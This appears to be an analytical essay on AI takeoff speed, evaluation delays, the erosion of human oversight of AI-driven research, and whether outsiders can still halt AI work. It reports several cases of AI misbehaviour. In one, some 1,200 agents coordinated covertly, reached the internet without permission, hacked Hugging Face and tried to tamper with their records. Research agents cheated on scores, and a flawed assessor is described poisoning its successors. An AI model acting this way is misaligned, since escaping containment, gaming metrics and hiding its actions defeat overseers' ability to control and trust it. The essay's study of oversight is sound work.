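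The overshoot is larger if the doubling time shrinks during the delay. Suppose a company estimates a doubling time of two months and expects to overshoot by a factor of 2.8 during a three-month delay. If the first doubling does take two months but the second takes one, the factor is 4. If the third would take two weeks, a decision that comes two weeks late raises the factor to 8.

Doubling times have already shrunk on one widely used measure, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. According to *METR time horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but for models released since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half months. By this measure, the overshoot from a three-month delay has risen from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 1.8.

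The delay includes the time it takes to run tests, interpret them, agree on a response and carry it out. Noticing a problem can take longest. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that for eleven months it had missed a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use, here chemical and biological misuse (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This wasn't a case of a model overshooting a threshold, but if a dangerous ability doubled every four months and went unnoticed for eleven, the overshoot would be nearly sevenfold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose.

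Outsiders usually start later than the developer and see less. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess it before its release. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Brinsa also points out that a company can already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. If a regulator learns of models only when they launch, this period of internal use adds to the delay.

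### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate these delays. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models already did so well on most tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer learn much from the tests. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

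METR judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't do some job, as many as one in six of their colleagues might still disagree. METR also criticised the way the questions were framed and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it.

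METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. But this evidence came after Anthropic had released the model. The delay did no harm because the model was too weak to be dangerous in this way, but with a stronger model, evidence gathered after release would have come too late.

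Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July. The public version put the speed-up from AI below twofold, but the confidential version stated this with less certainty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

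In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced the crossing on 10 November. If models' time horizons double every three and a half months, they would slightly more than double in that time.

Anthropic already had an estimate close to the threshold in August, so a shortage of data explains at most part of the delay. An uncertain estimate just below the threshold is practically the same as one just above it, but the policy requires a response only to the second. A rule that took effect once a crossing was plausible could have removed most of the delay, though it would also have produced more false alarms.

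Outside experts were no quicker to see the change. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Without access to Anthropic's internal data, METR would probably have noticed even later.

### What the tests can measure

The delay formula greatly simplifies "ability" by treating it as a quantity that can double. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same amount of heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If a test measured whether AI could make scientific breakthroughs, a rise from 0% to 5% would transform the world, while a rise from 90% to 95% would matter much less.

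An overshoot factor means little without the measure it applies to. On METR's time horizon, a factor of 1.7 means that a model that could do ten-hour tasks can now do 17-hour tasks, but nobody knows how much more dangerous that makes it.

The doubling time also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their model training. Progress may not have sped up in other areas.

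Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, based on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is good evidence that AI is further from doing whole research projects than the benchmark suggests. But a constant gap wouldn't reduce overshoot. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at three and a half months each, AI would reach a given level about a year and a half later and then pass it just as quickly. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is more relevant to overshoot. If that continues, the doubling time in real research is longer, and people have more time to respond.

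The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated in March 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the recent pace. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* describes the same problem with older models. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out fifteen months apart and Sonnet was obviously better. Such a test can reveal a trend over several years but not the month in which a model crossed a threshold.

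Evaluators can write harder tests, but AI may quickly outgrow those too. Cotra had expected AI agents to fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. Ten months before the year ended, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this was no longer very plausible, and that METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents.

Research ability is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgement that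 research needs. But people often have to grade tests like these, which takes longer than running a program, so the tests closest to real research may also add the most delay.

Experiments with human developers have become less reliable for a different reason. Some developers withheld tasks from METR's newer study because they expected AI to speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If the tasks AI helps with most are missing, the study will underestimate how much AI speeds up developers' work.

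### Many copies at once

Overshoot can also happen without any delay in testing, if a slightly better model lets a company do far more. When a model first becomes good enough for a new job, the company can run many copies of it at once on chips it already owns and has been using for training and serving customers. Bostrom uses the term "hardware overhang" for a stock of computing power that new software can suddenly exploit.

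Suppose a research project takes 50 steps in a row, and one serious mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of its projects, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. A tester who looked only at single steps would see a gain of four percentage points. A company might not use the weaker agent at all, because its staff would waste too much time finding the few good results, but it might have 100,000 copies of the stronger agent at work within a week.

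The delay formula leaves out this kind of jump because it assumes smooth growth. If moving chips to the new agents made the company's research eight times as productive in a week, and productivity then doubled every four months, research would be about 13 times as productive after a three-month delay as it was before the jump. Without the jump, it would be 1.7 times as productive.

Outsiders could easily underestimate the jump. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The figure is very rough, but someone who tries a model in a chat window learns little about what a company can do with a data centre full of copies.

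Duplicated work and a shortage of chips for experiments would still make real jumps smaller than the number of copies suggests.

A badly designed pause could make a later jump bigger. Suppose a government stops companies from training larger models for a year, but they keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. If their training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, the first model after the pause could use nine times the effective compute of the last model before it. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A pause on public releases alone, like the one Anthropic began in November, could also make the next release a bigger jump if the company kept improving its models internally.

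### Safety buffers

Companies can allow for delay by setting an alarm well below the level that worries them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, did this with a "safety buffer". The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

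In Anthropic's later example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after a test and the company finds out three months later, which leaves about seven months to act. If progress doubles in speed, the buffer lasts only five months, and the same three-month delay leaves less than two.

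Anthropic has since dropped the fixed buffer. A 2024 revision allowed up to six months of other improvements to build up between full rounds of testing, and under the current policy the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration does include a different kind of margin, because it covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

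People who expect gradual progress reply that early warnings keep overshoot small enough to manage. The events of 2026 partly support them. Anthropic's evidence in February was inadequate and its November announcement may have been months late, but METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low both times. A company can reach twice an early-warning level without harm if the dangerous level is much higher.

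The reply holds as long as the dangerous level is more than 2^(*L*/*D*) times the warning level. If it is ten times the warning level, a delay of almost four months is safe unless the doubling time falls below about five weeks. But no one has shown that the gap is tenfold. The calculation also assumes that the tests can detect the warning level, that no sudden jump occurs, and that the company acts on the alarm. If the company responds only with another report, the growth continues and the delay gets longer.

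A buffer in time would adapt better to faster progress than a fixed buffer in compute. A company that needs four months to respond could forecast what its models will be able to do in four months and act on that forecast now. METR took a step in this direction when it assessed whether GPT-5 "or near-future models" could cause a catastrophic loss of control, as its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. The method depends on good forecasts, and Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts for 2026 were both too low. A company that used such forecasts should therefore look further ahead than the four months it expects to need.

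## Why does human oversight weaken as AI takes over research?

A longer warning helps only if people can still understand, judge, correct and stop the systems it concerns. As AI takes over research, people can lose all four abilities, though not at the same time or for the same reason. Some of the loss comes from how much AI produces and how fast, and would happen even if every result were correct and honestly reported.

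### More than people can read

As AI takes over research, people's understanding of the work weakens first. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, the company reported that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". A company in this position can slow down to its reviewers' pace, review less carefully, or let AI do more of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase.

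Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of less careful review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People continued to formally review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Reviewers seem to be writing about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code.

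Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, since AI may write wordier code with fewer mistakes per line. But some researchers say they have stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who thought people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier. Roon wrote that they now have to ask another copy of the model to read it.

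### Faster than people can decide

Hiring more people to review an agent's work doesn't help much when the agent needs an answer before it can take its next step. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the person supervising an agent has to use it for their own work, approve its actions, check its choices, judge whether each step is safe and foresee where the steps might lead.

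Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and a careful answer takes two minutes. One agent then takes up more than three hours of the supervisor's day, and three agents take up ten. The supervisor will soon start approving requests without much thought, or give the agents permission in advance.

Leading companies are moving towards giving AI agents permission in advance. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic one stage below this, as Bodkin and colleagues report, and said the company was pushing towards it.

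Monitoring by exception means that people look only when something seems wrong. They can still stop everything, but they lose most of their chances to stop one bad step before other work builds on it. Correcting a mistake then takes more effort, because they have to undo the later work too. As rounds of self-improvement get shorter, each review holds up more progress, so managers have a growing reason to interrupt less.

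### Out of practice

People also get worse at judging work they no longer do. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), overseers build and maintain their competence through practice, and AI is now doing the work that gave them that practice. A better system can therefore weaken oversight, because people hand more work over to it and use their own judgement less often.

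Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts, code reading and debugging, and on average it didn't make them significantly more efficient. But the experiments tested how people learn a skill, so they are weak evidence about how people lose one. An engineer with 20 years' experience may keep good judgement long after giving up coding, while a new colleague never acquires it. A company might not notice the loss until its older staff retire, so this decline would matter fairly little in a takeoff lasting two or three years.

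Familiarity with a particular system fades much sooner. If AI rewrites most of a codebase between January and August, someone who knew it well in January no longer does. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues add that people who participate less in research lose both opportunities to find problems and the expertise to fix them.

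### Too hard to judge

Even well-practised people struggle with questions that have no clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photo contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong.

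Researchers can't directly test many of the questions in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They can't put a powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. Instead, they study weaker systems or measure stand-ins, such as honesty in an evaluation, and then have to judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

Combining results is also hard because studies can share the same errors. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be one in ten if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Real studies fall somewhere in between, and those done by agents that share training data and methods are probably closer to the second case than those done by a mixed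 group of human researchers.

People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no one would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

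In most sciences, experiments eventually contradict wrong ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", an idea physicists gave up after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A mistake about whether an AI system is safe, however, might be discovered only after the company had deployed the system, when the mistake could be impossible to correct. This argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. Companies still learn a lot from the mistakes today's models make after release.

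### Flawed successors

Errors can also pass from one system to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. If an early assessment wrongly finds a flawed system safe, that system then helps assess the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" the development of its successors.

Suppose each generation of AI has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that the assessment misses. After ten generations, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 40%. People have a decade to discover the problem if a new generation arrives every year, but less than a year if one arrives every month.

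This mainly makes it harder for people to correct the system, because they would have to find out which generation introduced the flaw and might have to rebuild everything since. The 5% wouldn't stay constant. A flawed assessor would raise it, while better tests could lower it.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

If people understand less and less of what they approve, their approval may at some point become meaningless. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this point the Cognitive Integrity Threshold in a position paper, *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. For a given job, it is the least understanding an overseer needs to find errors in a plausible answer, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to halt the work or call for help. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another. Below the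 threshold, people provide only "empty oversight", meaning they still approve the work but couldn't take charge if something went wrong.

Overseers need to understand the work, but they needn't be able to do all of it. A software engineer can forget a programming language's exact syntax, but has to know what a program assumes and how it could fail. Even someone who questions every AI suggestion today could fall below the level of skill that oversight requires after several years of rarely working anything out unaided.

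Lin and colleagues propose testing overseers without AI help, for example by planting a bug in a program and seeing whether the engineer can diagnose it. They report no trial of such a test and don't say how high the threshold is for any job. For now the threshold is only a definition, so a company couldn't use it to tell whether its staff had fallen below it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in October 2026. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe. They then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for it, even if AI did nearly everything. The auditors give short notice so that people can't cram.

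The team must explain in depth how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their choices. They also need a good general knowledge of the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain the trained model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone can answer for each important aspect.

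If the team fails, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

A company could audit a random sample of its research instead of all of it. If nobody properly understands a quarter of the research, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If nobody properly understands 5% of it, reaching the same 99% chance takes 90 audits.

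No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time. Apart from setting up access, the company would spend only 150 hours on it, a small amount for a company with thousands of employees. The pilot would show whether auditors agree with one another, but if they found few gaps, it couldn't show whether that was because the staff understood their work or because the audits were too easy.

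The audits are also limited by design, because errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures. A team could explain its safety evaluation perfectly and still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Comprehension audits would therefore help people keep their understanding, but do much less to improve the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### Can AI oversee AI?

The main reply to these worries is that AI can check AI's work, so people don't need to read everything. AI reads about as fast as it writes and doesn't get out of practice. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. That is an improvement, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

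Finding bugs is a fairly well-defined task, however, and AI does much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

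Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. In a November rerun (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Wang, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%, but the gap between it and the experts is probably real. Developers might be able to close part of that gap. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

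TASTE scores models on their agreement with experts, but the experts can be wrong. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so human judgement of research plans wasn't very reliable to begin with. A model with better judgement than the experts could get the same low score as a model with bad judgement. A company deciding whether to trust an AI reviewer would also have trouble telling the two apart.

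AI does far better when an experiment can settle a question. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than recruited experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents repair failures in other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for half an hour at a time, and built on one another's results for up to two days. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them.

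The agents reduced all ten failures, and their top methods also improved the score on every hidden benchmark. According to an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best method closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 82% for deception. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed fixes, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could try around 150 methods, while each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

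A weaker model can help make a stronger one safer, at least for faults that people already know about. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version.

In each of these cases, someone had already identified the failure and found a way to measure it. The agents only had to raise a score, and they soon learned whether they had succeeded. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the result depended on people having measured each fault in several ways. But a reviewer can't tell from any score whether ten benchmarks cover everything that might go wrong with a model, and a new kind of failure has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their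 results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and their later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

Feedback could also get slower. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing a fix would take days instead of half an hour. Alignment research could then fall behind the growth in AI ability even while it makes progress.

The agents needed supervision. A monitor found that they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. According to Chan and colleagues, recent models have become harder to monitor.

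AI can take over much of the checking that has clear answers, leaving people more time for the rest. But the rest includes judging research, which AI reviewers still do poorly, and a company would have trouble telling whether they had improved.

### Sudden or gradual?

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of fading. As long as nothing unusual happens, AI makes up for people's missing understanding, so tests pass and people don't discover what they no longer know until a crisis. This explains why people might notice the loss suddenly, but it doesn't show that the loss itself is sudden, and most of its causes work gradually.

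A better argument for a steep drop assumes a system with many components, in which people can trace a fault only if they understand every component involved. If understanding one component makes them no more or less likely to understand another, their chances of tracing a fault are as follows:

| Share of components that people understand | Faults in one component that they can trace | Faults across four components that they can trace |
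|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |

A steady decline in how well people understand the research can cause them to lose control over complicated problems much faster. This might look like a threshold from outside, but where it appeared would depend on the kind of fault.

Oversight weakens gradually, and some parts of it weaken faster than others. But oversight of a particular decision can fail at a definite point, when finding the problem takes longer than the time left to act. For example, a team that needs three weeks to trace a fault has plenty of time if each system takes six months to build its successor. If that time shrinks to two weeks, the same team, though just as skilled, finds the fault only after the successor is running.

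## Can outside intervention still work after the threshold?

When a company's own staff find a fault too late, outsiders may still be able to act. A government could order the data centre to shut down, chipmakers could stop supplying it, and investors could stop paying for it. These powers outlast the crossover because none depends on people doing most of the research. They fail if the system or its owner becomes strong enough to resist, or if society comes to rely on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Either could happen well before or long after the crossover.

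### A decisive lead

Bostrom thinks outsiders could lose their chance to intervene mainly because one project might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whether a project gets one depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. If the rival is four months behind, the leader finishes a one-week takeoff before the rival starts, whereas several projects go through a ten-year takeoff at the same time.

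Faster progress also makes the same time lead matter more. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a four-month lead means having about twice as much effective compute. If progress were ten times as fast and rivals still needed four months to catch up, the lead would mean having about 1,500 times as much. Ord likewise expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

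Having 1,500 times the effective compute would not make the leader proportionally more powerful, because it would still have to turn its research into weapons, money or political influence. Experiments and setting up supply chains for new materials take time, so even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology very much. Cyberattacks are more worrying because they need no factories. Rivals might also attack first if they expected to fall hopelessly behind.

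Kokotajlo argues that even a modest lead can be enough to win. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850, long after these conquests. Cortés's victory is weaker evidence about technology than it looks, because he had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed much of the population. But it does show that a small force can win by exploiting other people's divisions, which an AI system or its owner might also do.

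Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". This could happen just because governments are slow, even if nobody dominates the world. Suppose AI progress is ten times as fast as today. In the nine months a legislature might take to pass a law, AI would advance as much as it would in seven and a half years at today's pace. If a law passed before the speed-up had already given a regulator the power to halt the work, and the regulator needed a week to use it, AI would advance only as much as it would in about ten weeks at today's pace.

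The larger jumps between models that Ord warns about would also remove some of people's reasons to act. Governments often pass safety laws after an accident, but in a fast takeoff the first accident serious enough to persuade them might involve a system they could no longer stop.

### How long people keep control of the inputs

The best reason to think outside intervention can still work after the threshold is that AI depends on chips, electricity, buildings and money that people control. This gives people several ways to intervene, some much faster than others (times are approximate).

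| Intervention | Who could do it | Time to take effect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting work in a data centre | Its operator, or a government with authority over it | Minutes to days | Copies running elsewhere, or heavy reliance on the services it provides |
| Cutting off new chips | Chipmakers and the governments that regulate them | Months to years | Better software for chips the company already has |
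| Cutting off money | Investors, lenders and customers | Months | Large savings, or funding from a government |
| Refusing permits or power for new buildings | Local and national authorities | Years | Spare capacity in existing buildings |

Only the first works quickly enough for a fast takeoff. A software-driven explosion by definition needs no new chips, so it could happen on chips already installed even if a government cut off the supply. Cutting off the supply would help much more if experiments turned out to need ever more compute, or if progress were slow for some other reason.

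Someone with the authority to halt a data centre can do it quickly, but first they have to find out that something is wrong. They can also halt only the machines they know about, and AI systems don't always stay where people put them. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

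Running many copies of an advanced model takes a lot of expensive chips, so an escaped system couldn't do much on a few stolen laptops. But an agent that had taken over machines in another company's data centre would keep running after its owner's data centre was shut down. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would make a shutdown order much more likely to reach every copy.

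Progress could also be spread over many projects, as Hanson expects. That would make it harder for any one project to dominate the world, since its rivals would have similar systems, but it would also make dangerous work harder to stop. If twelve companies in five countries were doing the same work, a government that wanted to halt it would need the cooperation of four others, instead of having one data centre to close.

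People could also use other AI systems to help them respond. In cybersecurity, attack and defence can both run at machine speed, so AI might help defenders keep up. Defence is harder in biology. AI could design a vaccine as fast as someone else's AI designed a virus, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person, while the virus would spread by itself. A government would also need to trust the AI systems advising it, which is difficult if the emergency began because people had trusted a similar system too much.

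### Losing the chance before the crossover

People could lose the ability to change the outcome while they still did most AI research. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. This might come years before any AI system holds political power. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

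- **Competition.** A company keeps a superhuman system confined because nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers are about to build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- **Dependence.** Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- **Persuasion.** AI tools have made public debate so tribal that companies and governments no longer take warnings seriously. The AI is not very capable at anything except persuasion.

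Economic statistics might give no warning. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, so the economy hardly changes and growth figures look normal. But the system is clever enough to convince a government that its safeguards are adequate, and the people asking for stronger safeguards lose the argument.

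The point of no return is useful for planning but almost impossible to observe. Kokotajlo accepts that influence might fade over several years and that this may already have begun. If so, there is no single day to look for. It is easier to ask how hard it would be to reverse a particular decision. Suppose a tax authority starts using AI to process returns. In the first year, it could go back to its human staff within a week. Five years later, the AI can still be switched off, but the staff have retired, and going back would take two years of hiring and training, about a hundred times as long.

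### Handing over decisions

Some people think humanity should eventually give up part of its control deliberately. In November 2026 this became a public dispute between AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show they are safer.

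Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured leaving decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI also spoke in favour of human agency. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, and that only some welcome it.

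Amodei said that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). He also wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused rival chief executives of using slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

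Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for one car but less so for a government that gives AI thousands of tasks, each harmless by itself. The comparison also leaves out two things that make it fairly safe to let AI drive. People can count accidents, and a city can take the cars off the road if accidents increase. If AI decided which AI systems to train next, people would struggle to measure how good its decisions were. If it also decided who could overrule it, they would have no way to take the power back.

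Whether people can reverse the handover therefore matters more than how many decisions they hand over. A health service that lets AI send out ambulances can go back to human dispatchers within a week if it keeps them trained. The dispute in November hardly touched on this, perhaps because "free will" is easier to argue about on social media than procedures for reversing a decision.

### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

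Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be just as great in a slow takeoff. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. They think rapid self-improvement is decently likely, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They care about fast takeoff because it could leave people with very little time once the danger was obvious. They point out that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and then two days to travel the rest of the way.

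They could be right about the outcome if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to systems strong enough to resist correction. In that case, the extra practice people get from a slow takeoff wouldn't prepare them for the stronger systems. But if the lessons do carry over, the speed of takeoff matters a great deal, because people need time to learn from one model before the next arrives.

The purpose of a slowdown depends on which view is right. If practice helps, going slower reduces the risk directly. If it doesn't, a slowdown is mainly useful for giving people time to agree to stop, and a government that slowed AI down and then continued to superintelligence would have gained little. Both views support acting early, since neither gives reason to expect a clear warning with plenty of time left.

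### Speed limits, pauses and the power to halt work

A speed limit would cap how much AI may improve in a given period. Its advantage is that regulators needn't know which level of ability is dangerous. If ability may rise by at most 10% a month and people take four months to notice a problem and act, ability can rise by at most 46% in that time. An enforced pause would instead require developers to stop at a set level of ability until someone is satisfied that it is safe to continue. A pause gives reviewers more time but requires somebody to choose the right level in advance. Both depend on measuring ability, which people currently do badly.

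Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This would be much less disruptive than closing the whole building, which may also be serving hospitals and banks, so officials would be more likely to do it on uncertain evidence. But the operator has to know which workloads are AI research, and a company that wanted to continue could disguise them.

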